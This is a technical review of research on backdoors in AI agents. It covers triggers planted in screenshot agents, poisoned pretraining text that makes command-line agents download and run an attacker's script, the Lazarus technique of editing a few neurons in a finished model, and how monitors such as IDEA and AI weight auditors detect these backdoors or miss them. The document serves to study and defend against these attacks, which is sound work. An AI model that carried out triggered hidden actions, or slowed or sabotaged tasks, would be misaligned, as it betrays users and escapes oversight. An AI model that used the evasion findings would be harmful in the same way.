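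An attack's success can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the user's task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced text about the task with a generic warning, ASR for GPT-4o on the web tasks fell from 62.1% to 1.1%. But for GPT-4-Turbo working from desktop screenshots alone, it fell only from 93.3% to 90.0%. The second setting is closer to *AgentRAE*, whose agents also rely on screenshots, so the generic wording is unlikely to explain the low baseline by itself.

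The success rule explains a little more of the gap. The baseline averages three actions, including returning to the home screen, which almost never happened (at most 0.10% of cases). The rate for clicks alone was higher, between 2.01% and 5.57%, but still far below 86%.

That leaves the notification format and the agents themselves as possible explanations. A 7B model trained narrowly on recorded phone tasks may be poor at following instructions it finds on the screen. If so, the low figure is no reassurance about more capable agents. No experiment varied one factor at a time, so this remains a guess.

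The original study's figure may also be higher because it counted each click on a pop-up as a separate success. Clicking had no effect, and a new pop-up appeared whenever the screen had room for it, so an agent that clicked once could face much the same situation at the next step and click again. Most attacked desktop tasks reached the 15-step limit. The study's figure therefore differs from the share of tasks with at least one such click.

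*AgentRAE* concludes from its baseline that misleading notification text alone cannot force phone agents to take arbitrary actions. That is reasonable for the two agents it tested, but it does not hold for misleading text on phones in general. In MobileWorldSafety, the Android test described earlier, instructions planted in app content often succeeded at least partly once an agent reached them. So the gap between 2% and 90% in *AgentRAE* is not a general measure of how much more dangerous backdoors are than prompt injection.

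### How long the agent takes to respond

*SlowBA* reports no ASR because a delay is a matter of degree. Its main measures are the percentage increases in response length, response time and energy use when the trigger is present:

Increase = (value with trigger − value without trigger) ÷ value without trigger × 100%

The attacked agent was GUI-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. The main tests used the 3B version on web, desktop and Android screens. The clean columns show accuracy on screens without a trigger.

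| Platform | Increase in length | Increase in response time | Increase in energy | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 358.52% | 66.92% | 65.41% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Desktop | 256.50% | 143.06% | 31.40% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| Android | 178.14% | 191.23% | 25.14% | 43.6% | 38.4% |

Responses on web screens became about 4.6 times as long (an increase of 358.52%), going from an average of 158 tokens (word fragments) to 722, but response time rose by only two thirds. On Android, the increase in length was half as large, and the increase in time was nearly three times as large. The researchers used length as a stand-in for time because they had found a strong correlation between the two (0.81). Only the time matters to a user, and these results suggest that length is a poor stand-in for it when comparing platforms.

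Response times are also noisy. When the researchers only compressed the screenshots, for comparison, response time on Android fell by 31% even though response length barely changed. On desktop screens, compression raised response time by 16%. The backdoor's effect is well outside that range, but smaller differences in time may be noise.

*SlowBA* describes the agent's actions as largely correct even when the backdoor, which is meant only to waste time, is active. On desktop and Android screens, the trigger lowered the backdoored agent's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, or slightly raised it. On web screens, accuracy fell from 63.1% without the trigger to 49.3% with it. The trigger also lowered the untampered agent's accuracy on web screens, from 67.5% to 60.5%, so the backdoor accounts for about 7 points of the 13.8-point drop.

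On web screens, the 7B version of the agent slowed down by 103.47%, which was more than the 3B version, and its responses lengthened by 242.00%, which was less. In a live test on a Chinese railway website, buying a ticket took 15.47 seconds with the trigger and 8.98 seconds without it. The last seats on a popular train could sell out in those few seconds. To turn such results into an ASR, a tester would have to set a limit, such as 12 seconds, and count the triggered cases that exceed it. The averages alone do not show whether every response is somewhat slow or a few are extremely slow.

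Seven defences left most of the slowdown in place. Retraining on clean data reduced the increase in length the most, from 358.52% to 275.36%, and raised accuracy both with and without the trigger. The increase in time was 66.92% with no defence, 61.37% with retraining and 58.41% with image compression, but the timings vary too much to rank the three with confidence. Two established backdoor detection methods also made little difference, and with one of them the increase in length was larger (375.28%) than with no defence.

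### An action that varies with the screen

Most tests of backdoors in screenshot agents tie each trigger to one fixed action. *AdapAction* (2026) tests a backdoor whose unwanted action depends on the current screen and the user's instruction. It uses the AITZ and AndroidControl datasets, as the AgentGhost tests do. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives the detailed figures for Qwen2-VL.

| Model | Data | ASR | Clean exact match, untampered | Clean exact match, backdoored |
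|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | AITZ | 100% | 60.98% | 58.62% |
| 2B | AndroidControl | 96.55% | 65.52% | 61.06% |
| 7B | AITZ | 100% | 74.71% | 70.45% |
| 7B | AndroidControl | 100% | 76.10% | 75.93% |

Clean performance barely changed in the last row and fell by 2.4 to 4.5 points in the others. On AITZ, the agents chose the right type of action slightly more often than before, so the loss there came from wrong parameters, such as a misplaced click.

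An attack success rate of 100% is harder to interpret when the harmful action can vary. A test of a fixed action, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, has one expected answer. When several harmful actions would serve the attacker, the rate depends on which of them the tester counts as a success, so 100% may not reflect the same standard in both kinds of test.

The main finding is that a defence based on a language model flagged at least 94% of cases with fixed-action attacks, but only 38% of cases with the varying action. It also flagged 28% of clean cases. The paper's abstract describes the detection rate for fixed-action attacks as "nearly 100%". Kou and colleagues cite the same 38% and 28%.

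When the attack's action varied, the detector caught 38% of attacks but also flagged 28% of clean cases. Flagging 28% of cases at random would catch 28% of attacks, so the detector did only 10 points better than random flagging, compared with at least 66 points better when the action was fixed. With 100 cases of each kind, for example, a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if every attack used a fixed action, a defence that raises a false alarm on more than a quarter of clean cases would be hard to use in practice.

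### The figures side by side

The table gives the main result without defences for each model and test, or the range of results where a test had several parts. "Clean change" is the difference from the untampered model, measured in percentage points except in the OmniACT rows, which use points of OmniACT's own action score.

| Study and model | Size | Platform (data) | Unit | ASR | Clean change |
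|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 2B | Phone, desktop, web (ScreenSpot) | Element to locate | 94.1% | +0.6 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 7B | Phone, desktop, web (ScreenSpot) | Element to locate | 94.8% | −0.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 2B | Phone (AITW) | Step | 72.5–75.0% | −0.9 to +0.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 7B | Phone (AITW) | Step | 86.0–91.4% | −2.5 to +2.5 |
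| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 2B | Web (Mind2Web) | Step | 90.9–94.0% | +0.6 to +2.2 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL | 7B | Web (Mind2Web) | Step | 97.0–98.4% | −1.5 to −0.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL with GPT-4o | 2B, 7B | Web (OmniACT) | Element to locate | 82.2%, 87.5% | −0.6, −0.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2-VL with GPT-4o | 2B, 7B | Desktop (OmniACT) | Element to locate | 39.0%, 41.6% | +0.1, +0.4 |
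| *AgentRAE*, SeeClick-aitw | 7B | Phone (AITW) | Step | 95.59% | −2.6 |
| *AgentRAE*, OdysseyAgent | 7B | Phone (GUIOdyssey) | Step | 90.19–95.87% | −3.6 to −0.1 |
| *SlowBA*, GUI-R1 | 3B | Web, desktop, Android | Response | None (response time +67%, +143%, +191%) | −4.4, −1.2, −5.2 |
| *AdapAction*, Qwen2-VL | 2B | Phone (AITZ, AndroidControl) | Step | 100%, 96.55% | −2.4, −4.5 |
| *AdapAction*, Qwen2-VL | 7B | Phone (AITZ, AndroidControl) | Step | 100%, 100% | −4.3, −0.2 |

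The fairest comparisons are between the 2B and 7B models in the same test. The *SlowBA* row cannot be compared with any other because it reports a percentage increase in time, while the others report a share of cases. Rows that count elements cannot be compared with rows that count steps, even when both come from Ye and colleagues. The step-based rows cannot be used to rank attacks from different studies either, because the studies define success differently. Ye and colleagues count clicks that land on the trigger, *AgentRAE* counts the one action tied to each trigger, and *AdapAction* counts actions that vary. The two studies that used AITW also tested different models, so a difference of a few points between their results could come from the model, the success rule or the attack.

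## Results for agents that use the web, code and the command line

Attacks on agents that type commands are simpler to score than attacks on screen-reading agents, where researchers have to decide how close to the target a click must land. The attacker's command is either in the agent's output or not, and the program around the model normally runs any command in that output. But researchers differ on whether to count an attack as successful when the agent writes the command, when the command runs, or when it does damage.

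Feng and colleagues let agents work through whole tasks and checked how they behaved. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted the commands that a model wrote in reply to a request, without running them. The Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a model would continue a recorded session with the attacker's command. All three studies report attack success rates (ASR) above 90%, but only the one by Feng and colleagues comes close to measuring completed actions.

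### Seven attacks on four kinds of task

In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorAgent, agents answer questions from stored documents, write and run code, shop on web pages or control a vehicle. The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, a destructive operation such as deleting a database, the wrong purchase, or a dangerous manoeuvre such as a sudden stop. The benchmark includes seven published attacks, grouped by the part of the agent they corrupt:

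- planning, the plan an agent writes before it acts (BadChain and BadAgent)
- memory, the stored text it looks up (PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison)
- tools, what a program or web page returns to it (AdvAgent and DemonAgent)

The tools group overlaps with prompt injection.

Feng and colleagues report clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy under attack (success at the user's own task in triggered runs). They also average ASR by model family.

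| Model family | Planning attacks | Memory attacks | Tool attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory attacks had the highest average attack success rate in every model family except DeepSeek. The three figures in the GPT row, including the 77.97% for memory, are averages of the GPT models' success rates on questions, code and driving. The paper's abstract presents them as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted through later stages, which they don't measure.

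The averages also leave out the web tasks. Including them would raise Claude's average for planning attacks from 10.43% to 32.17% and lower its average for memory attacks from 54.82% to 41.12%.

### Web tasks

Only models that can read images took part in the web tests. The table shows clean accuracy and then the ASR for each attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | BadChain | PoisonedRAG | TrojanRAG | AgentPoison | AdvAgent | DemonAgent |
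|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.54% | 97.39% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.20% | 98.74% | 95.16% | 97.44% | 86.67% | 5.32% | 95.40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.16% | 0% | 4.52% | 3.57% | 8.91% | 2.53% | 4.53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.25% | 0% | 2.31% | 5.78% | 3.21% | 13.92% | 14.35% |

Clean accuracy is nearly the same for all four models, but five of the six attacks usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash and almost none worked on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. Seven of the 24 attack success rates are zero. A zero could mean the model ignored the attack or the poisoned text never reached it. Feng and colleagues do not say which, so the zeros are weak evidence of resistance.

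Under BadChain, both the attack and the ordinary task check succeeded in nearly all of the Claude agent's runs, so at least 95.7% of runs counted as a success for both the attacker and the user. But the attacker's stated aim on the web is a wrong selection or purchase, and an agent that bought the wrong item should fail the user's task. Either the check did not cover which item was bought, or the agent took the unwanted action in addition to making the correct purchase.

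### Code tasks

The code tests covered ten models. The first five in the table are closed commercial models and the others are open.

| Model | Clean accuracy | BadChain | PoisonedRAG | TrojanRAG | AgentPoison | AdvAgent | DemonAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.80% | 1.04% | 80.05% | 80.31% | 86.52% | 27.28% | 4.76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.54% | 41.67% | 92.31% | 91.43% | 76.49% | 85.37% | 7.05% |
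| GPT-4o-mini | 58.95% | 61.12% | 92.30% | 92.86% | 98.01% | 86.71% | 3.70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.83% | 51.37% | 58.69% | 90.71% | 78.39% | 78.95% | 4.29% |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.96% | 58.34% | 64.53% | 65.71% | 84.51% | 89.35% | 12.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.43% | 13.89% | 14.69% | 8.57% | 19.35% | 7.89% | 15.31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.43% | 19.45% | 14.53% | 31.43% | 16.35% | 86.48% | 12.62% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.59% | 22.22% | 36.17% | 84.29% | 68.00% | 40.91% | 12.83% |
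| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.45% | 18.31% | 56.36% | 62.86% | 88.34% | 51.35% | 17.37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.47% | 16.54% | 58.42% | 58.57% | 85.64% | 49.40% | 15.45% |

A model's result on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its result on another. BadChain succeeded against Claude in 1.04% of code runs and 97.39% of web runs. Against GPT-4o-mini, the three memory attacks succeeded in 92% to 98% of code runs but only 4% to 9% of web runs. For every open model, BadChain's success rate was at most 23% on code but above 92% in the driving task. Feng and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate in the driving task because each action changes the next situation.

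They also conclude that vulnerability depends more on which part of the agent the attacker corrupts than on the task. The code results support this only loosely. AdvAgent and DemonAgent both work through tools, but AdvAgent reached 89.35% while DemonAgent never exceeded 17.37%, so an average for "tool attacks" describes neither well.

More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5-mini had the highest clean accuracy, but its ASR for TrojanRAG was 90.71%. DeepSeek-R1's ASR stayed below 20% for every attack, but it solved only a quarter of the clean tasks. An agent that struggles to write working code may also struggle to carry out the attacker's operation.

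Accuracy again did not reveal the attack. Claude passed 85.40% of its code tasks with AgentPoison active, compared with 75.80% without it. The tests only check whether the code works, so an agent can pass them while deleting something else. The attack is unlikely to have improved Claude's coding, so the roughly ten-point rise probably reflects variation between runs. Smaller differences in these tables therefore deserve little weight.

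Feng and colleagues ran BadAgent only on the open models, where its ASR on code was between 7.49% and 10.45%. The original BadAgent trains the backdoor into the model, but the benchmark implements every attack as a change to one component of the agent. These low rates are therefore not comparable with the high rates for screenshot agents whose weights contain a backdoor.

Some backdoor detectors for plain language models look for words to which the suspect model assigns an unusually high probability. Feng and colleagues also tested whether this method works on agents. The agents assigned the attacker's words only a slightly higher probability than other words on average, and the gap varied between tasks. A detector based on this gap did modestly better than chance.

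The researchers' explanation is that harmful effects in an agent come late and mix with ordinary reasoning, retrieved text and tool output. A simpler reason may also be that six of the seven attacks worked through closed models as well, whose weights the researchers could not change, so the model itself was normal in those cases. The test is therefore better evidence about poisoned memory and tools than about backdoors in the weights.

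### A backdoor from poisoned web text

Hu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only publish text that a developer later collects for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They trained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent through three rounds of clean training. The attacker's command would download a script and run it on the user's machine.

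One trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The table gives the average of three training runs for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
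| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The "roughly 92%" in the paper's abstract is the 4B model's rate over 32 tries. On a single try, the same model wrote the attacker's command 50.9% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a user who runs one task once. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users.

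If every try with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success, whatever the prompt, 32 tries would have succeeded at least once on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

Nobody ran the commands, so Hu and colleagues had a second AI model assess a sample of them. It judged that 98.5% of those triggered by ordinary text would have worked in a terminal. Models trained without poison never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt had no trigger. These trigger-free prompts were general terminal tasks and harmless versions of the rare-string prompts. Neither closely resembles the requests that contained the ordinary-text trigger, so the false activation rate is less certain for that trigger, which is the more dangerous one.

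Performance on clean tasks did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4B models matched the correct command exactly on 11.5% of clean tasks, compared with 11.9% for an unpoisoned model. These agents are weak by current standards, and being weak again did not protect them from the attack.

Testing straight after pretraining would have been misleading. At that point, the 4B model's attack success rate (ASR) for ordinary text, over 32 tries, ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across training runs, with an average of 30.2%. The average rose to 92.0% after the first round of clean training, which taught the model the conversation format it would use as an agent, and barely changed in the two later rounds.

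### How much poison the attack needs

Boisvert and colleagues report that a small number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned as little as 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents.

| Share of poisoned text | ASR of the 4B model, rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Cutting the share of poisoned data tenfold removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Out of about 1,000 prompts, the attack succeeded on roughly 14 at the lowest share and 8 at the middle one. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to noise, since they trained only one model at each of those two shares. The 20.0% success rate before the cut was the best of three runs, which averaged 10.5%.

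They did not repeat this test with ordinary text. The abstract reports the 92% and the backdoor's survival at 0.0005% in the same sentence, but the two results come from different triggers. How well the more effective trigger would work with so little poisoned data is unknown.

### What three small models show about larger ones

ASR rose with model size for both triggers. For ordinary text, the weakest 4B run (87.9%) had a higher ASR than the strongest 1.7B run (83.5%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges overlap between 0.6B and 1.7B for ordinary text, and between all neighbouring model sizes for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

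The direction of the trend is credible within this range of model sizes, but it can't be used to predict results for commercial models. The largest model here has less than seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. The 92.7% rate also has almost no room to rise, so the single-try rate would be better to track in larger models.

All the models were trained on the same amount of text, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Developers usually give larger models more text, and the experiment does not show what happens when size and data grow together. Many developers also add a stage of high-quality data late in pretraining, whose effect on poison is unknown. The results are still a good reason not to assume that size protects a model. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable,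 but say that confirming this would take far larger training budgets.

Other experiments show no consistent relation between model size and ASR. On phone tasks, Ye and colleagues' 7B agent was more vulnerable than their 2B agent, but the two hardly differed when they only had to locate elements on a screen. Cheng and colleagues' weakest overall result came from a 7B model. In BackdoorAgent's code tests, DeepSeek-R1 (671B) had a lower ASR than Qwen2.5-72B for every attack in the table. These models differ in much besides size, so Hu and colleagues' design, which uses one architecture and one set of data, is more informative despite its small scale.

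### Lazarus: tampering without retraining

Unlike poisoned text, which works through training, the Lazarus technique in Zeng and colleagues' study requires no training of the model. Someone with write access to a finished model changes fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside it. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the core idea in February 2026. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

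Zeng and colleagues tested three open models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. In the main tests, the attacker's command was harmless and only printed a line of text. On Nemotron, ASR ranged from 98.6% to 100%, depending on where the trigger appeared and how long the session was. On Qwen, it was 83.7% in short sessions when the trigger appeared during the task. The smaller model was more vulnerable, although the two come from different developers.

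These rates come from recorded sessions, so they resemble the replay figures for screenshot agents. Zeng and colleagues say that tests in which the triggered model acts freely are still needed.

A backdoor's success also depends on the program that runs the model, because each agent program accepts commands only in its own format. In a further experiment, Qwen, after a single edit, produced the attacker's command in the correct format in 74.81% of cases for one program, 26.15% for a second and 40.00% for a third that was not used to prepare the edit. An ASR for a command-line agent should therefore be reported with the names of both the program and the model. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, accordingly uses three programs: Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

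The edited Nemotron ran through more than 2,100 trigger-free sessions for each trigger and produced the command in none of them. With that many sessions, a false activation rate of up to about 0.14% could still have gone unseen.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen's clean performance fell from 46.59% (41 of 88 tasks) to 42.05% (37 of 88) with either of two edits. With one attempt per task, chance could easily account for the drop, so it would give a buyer no reason to suspect anything.

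### Finding the edit in the weights

Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect 114 edited and 103 untouched models one at a time, without an original for comparison.

| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.81% | 0.00% | 27.19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Untouched | 0.97% | 0.00% | 99.03% |
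| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.14% | 41.23% | 2.63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Untouched | 1.94% | 93.20% | 4.85% |

Both auditors were usually right when they flagged a model, but neither could certify a model as safe. Opus cleared 47 of the edited models, while Astra cleared no models, edited or untouched.

A statistical detector, based partly on what the AI auditors had looked for, caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.43%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 untouched ones (9.68%). At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 1,000 models in a public library of 10,000 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the researchers split the variants between the training and test sets, so the detector was tested on models closely related to those it was trained on. It could perform worse on other models and other kinds of edit.

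### Safeguards that miss an edited model

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) introduced Lazarus to security staff on 10 November. Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models. These attacks can also lead an agent to run an attacker's code. A safeguard against poisoned data may do nothing about a later edit, and vice versa.

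| Safeguard | Poisoned pretraining text | Weights edited after training |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Can help, but has to catch almost all the poison | No use, because the data are clean |
| Testing on ordinary tasks | Revealed nothing | Revealed at most a small loss |
| Comparing weights with the original release | No use if the original already has the backdoor | Can reveal large changes to a few weights |
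| Restricting what the agent may run | Can prevent the harm | Can prevent the harm |

Checking every document and supervising every training run does not protect a developer from someone who can alter the finished model file, such as an employee. Several older backdoor defences are also poorly suited to this attack. Some look for clusters of poisoned examples, but this attack uses none. Others reconstruct the trigger by assuming that the model sorts inputs into fixed classes, whereas an agent writes commands. Prompt-injection filters look for hostile instructions, but the trigger can be harmless text. Removing inactive neurons, an established defence, might affect the edit, but Zeng and colleagues did not determine whether it does.

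Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare each model with its declared original before deployment and after every update. These edits change a few weights by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison, which is more cautious than the 91.43% might suggest. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but not that the file was safe when signed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the same point about records of a model's origin in general.

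Microsoft also advises customers to limit an agent's permissions, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its outgoing network traffic and require human approval for high-impact actions. Hu and colleagues favour similar controls, because the agent has to run the attacker's command whatever the trigger and however the backdoor was planted. Neither team tested such controls against its own backdoor, so there is no figure yet for how much harm they would prevent.

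## How detectors are scored

Zeng and colleagues scored their detector on how many edited models it caught and how many untouched ones it wrongly flagged. Both figures are needed because a detector could catch every backdoor by flagging every model, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. IDEA and ReAgent, two detectors built for agents, monitor the agent as it runs, so they classify steps or episodes instead of whole models.

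### Two rates and a threshold

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real backdoor activations that a detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags:

TPR = (real activations flagged ÷ all real activations) × 100%

FPR = (clean cases flagged ÷ all clean cases) × 100%

The FPR describes the detector, whereas the false activation rate describes the agent.

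Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms but can also cause the detector to miss more attacks. Suppose four clean steps score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two triggered steps score 4 and 7. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector catches both triggered steps but also flags one of the four clean ones. With a threshold of 6.5, it raises no false alarms but catches only one of the two triggered steps.

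Researchers often summarise all possible thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. An equivalent definition, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses, is the chance that a random triggered case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(triggered > clean) + ½ × P(triggered = clean)

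The example has eight pairs, each with one triggered and one clean step. The triggered step scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be fixed first

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates too high for practical use. A detector's performance when 40% of ordinary steps set off an alarm counts as much as its performance when 1% do.

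Gao's results show that AUROC can be a poor guide to how well a monitor performs at a fixed false-alarm limit. The monitors read a model's internal activity to detect risky inputs, refusals and successful prompt injections, not backdoors, but the scores are calculated the same way. With thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64.2% of cases, while another with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38. In an exploratory test, a change to one monitor lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% limit the changed version caught more cases (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms.

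The alternative is to fix a tolerable FPR and compare detectors by their TPR at that level. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) set such a standard before testing whether a language model could detect backdoors by reviewing the changes that fine-tuning made to another model. To pass, the reviewer had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored updates and no more than 9 of the 320 clean ones (2.8%). The defence tested in *AdapAction* flagged 28% of clean cases, so it would fail a limit like this whatever its TPR.

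### What IDEA checks

Kou and colleagues built IDEA on the assumption that the user's instruction normally decides where an agent acts. When a backdoor fires, something on the screen takes control instead. IDEA examines each step before the agent carries out its action:

1. It measures how far the model's internal state lies from its usual state on clean steps. About 5% of clean steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones are unusual enough to go further. For all others the check ends here, without an alarm.
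2. It replaces the instruction with up to four others, each naming a different element on the screen, and measures how far the internal state moves. A small movement suggests that the instruction has lost control.
3. It blurs up to four regions of the screen, one at a time, and measures the movement again. A large movement suggests that one region is controlling the action.
4. It compares both results with those for clean steps that are equally unusual, and combines them into a score.

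The formula for the score is

score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

where u is how far the strongest region's effect exceeds the normal level, and v is how far the instruction's effect falls short of it. Both are in standard deviations of clean steps. On one triggered step, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, which gives a score of 3.87 against an alarm threshold of 1.15. On another, the instruction had more effect than usual, so v was negative (−1.73) and counted as zero. The alarm came from u alone, which was 5.00.

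IDEA requires the model's weights and clean steps, but no examples of attacks. It adds 9% to 10% to the time of a clean step, while a step that goes through the full check takes about as long as two ordinary ones. Each alarm also marks a region of the screen, which helps the person reviewing it. The centre of that region was inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for three of the victims, and in 49% for a fourth.

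### Setting the threshold on clean data

The clean steps came from episodes that the victims had not trained on. Kou and colleagues divided them by app into four groups, with no app in more than one. They used the first group to define the usual internal state, two more to set the thresholds, and the last to measure the false-positive rate. They repeated the division 20 times and averaged the results.

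The alarm threshold was set by sorting the scores of n clean steps from lowest to highest and, for a target false-alarm rate α, taking the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 300 steps and a 1% target, that is position 298, so only two clean steps score higher. With a 0.5% target, it is position 300, the highest score, so the threshold depends on a single unusual screen.

Averaged over the 20 divisions, the measured FPR was between 0.6% and 0.8% for each victim, under the 1% target, but in the worst division it was 2.3% (7 of 298 steps). The method guarantees the target only on average over many divisions, whereas a real defender has one set of clean steps and one threshold. By a formula Gao gives, a defender who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold meets a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent clean cases. A 1% limit requires at least 299, about as many as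 the 246 to 359 steps used to set IDEA's final threshold.

Both kinds of guarantee also depend on the screens in daily use resembling the calibration data. In one of Gao's tests the screens differed from that data, and thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10% produced false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

### Which triggered steps count

Kou and colleagues calculate the TPR only over steps on which the victim agent obeyed the trigger. If the agent ignores the trigger and does its job, there is no activation to detect, and counting the step as a miss would penalise the detector for correctly not flagging it.

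The table compares the number of such steps with the ASR from the admission check that each victim had to pass beforehand.

| Attack family | Trigger and unwanted action | ASR in the admission check | Steps obeyed in the detection test, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | An icon; the agent clicks a fixed point | 99.9% | 998 |
| Popup | A banner; the agent clicks it | 100.0% | 1,000 |
| TypeText | An icon; the agent types the attacker's text | 98.8% | 858 |
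| Grounding | An icon that can appear anywhere; the agent clicks it | 99.4% | 908 |
| Adaptive-Blend | A faint image over the whole screen; the agent performs the attacker's action | 98.1% | 981 |

The detection test ran on different software from the admission check and applied stricter rules, such as requiring typed text to match exactly. For Grounding, the admission check accepted a click anywhere on the trigger, while the detection test required a click close to its centre. Under the looser rule, 997 steps would have counted instead of 908.

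The choice hardly affects IDEA's result for Grounding, which is 96.2% under the strict rule and 96.1% under the loose one. It matters more for estimating the share of attacks that succeed undetected, which is the ASR multiplied by the share of activations the detector misses. Both figures have to come from the same test. IDEA missed 10.2% of Adaptive-Blend activations, so that attack would succeed without an alarm on about 10% of triggered steps.

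### IDEA against a simpler test

The first stage of IDEA, a distance test, can serve as a detector by itself if its threshold is strict enough. Kou and colleagues included it among the 13 existing or adapted detectors they ran for comparison. The table shows the TPR at the two targets and the AUROC for both the full IDEA method and the distance test alone.

| Attack family | IDEA, 1% | Distance test, 1% | IDEA, 0.5% | Distance test, 0.5% | IDEA, AUROC | Distance test, AUROC |
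|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Popup | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TypeText | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grounding | 96.2% | 53.2% | 70.2% | 27.6% | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 89.8% | 89.1% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Average | 97.2% | 88.4% | 84.4% | 78.8% | – | – |

On Grounding, the two detectors differ by 0.002 in AUROC and by 43 points in TPR at the 1% false-alarm target. The distance test ranks nearly all the triggered steps above nearly all the clean ones, but the few clean steps it ranks highest are mixed in with almost half of the triggered steps. If the defender could accept false alarms on 5% of clean steps, the distance test would catch about 98% of triggered steps. This problem barely lowers AUROC because it affects only the first few per cent of the curve.

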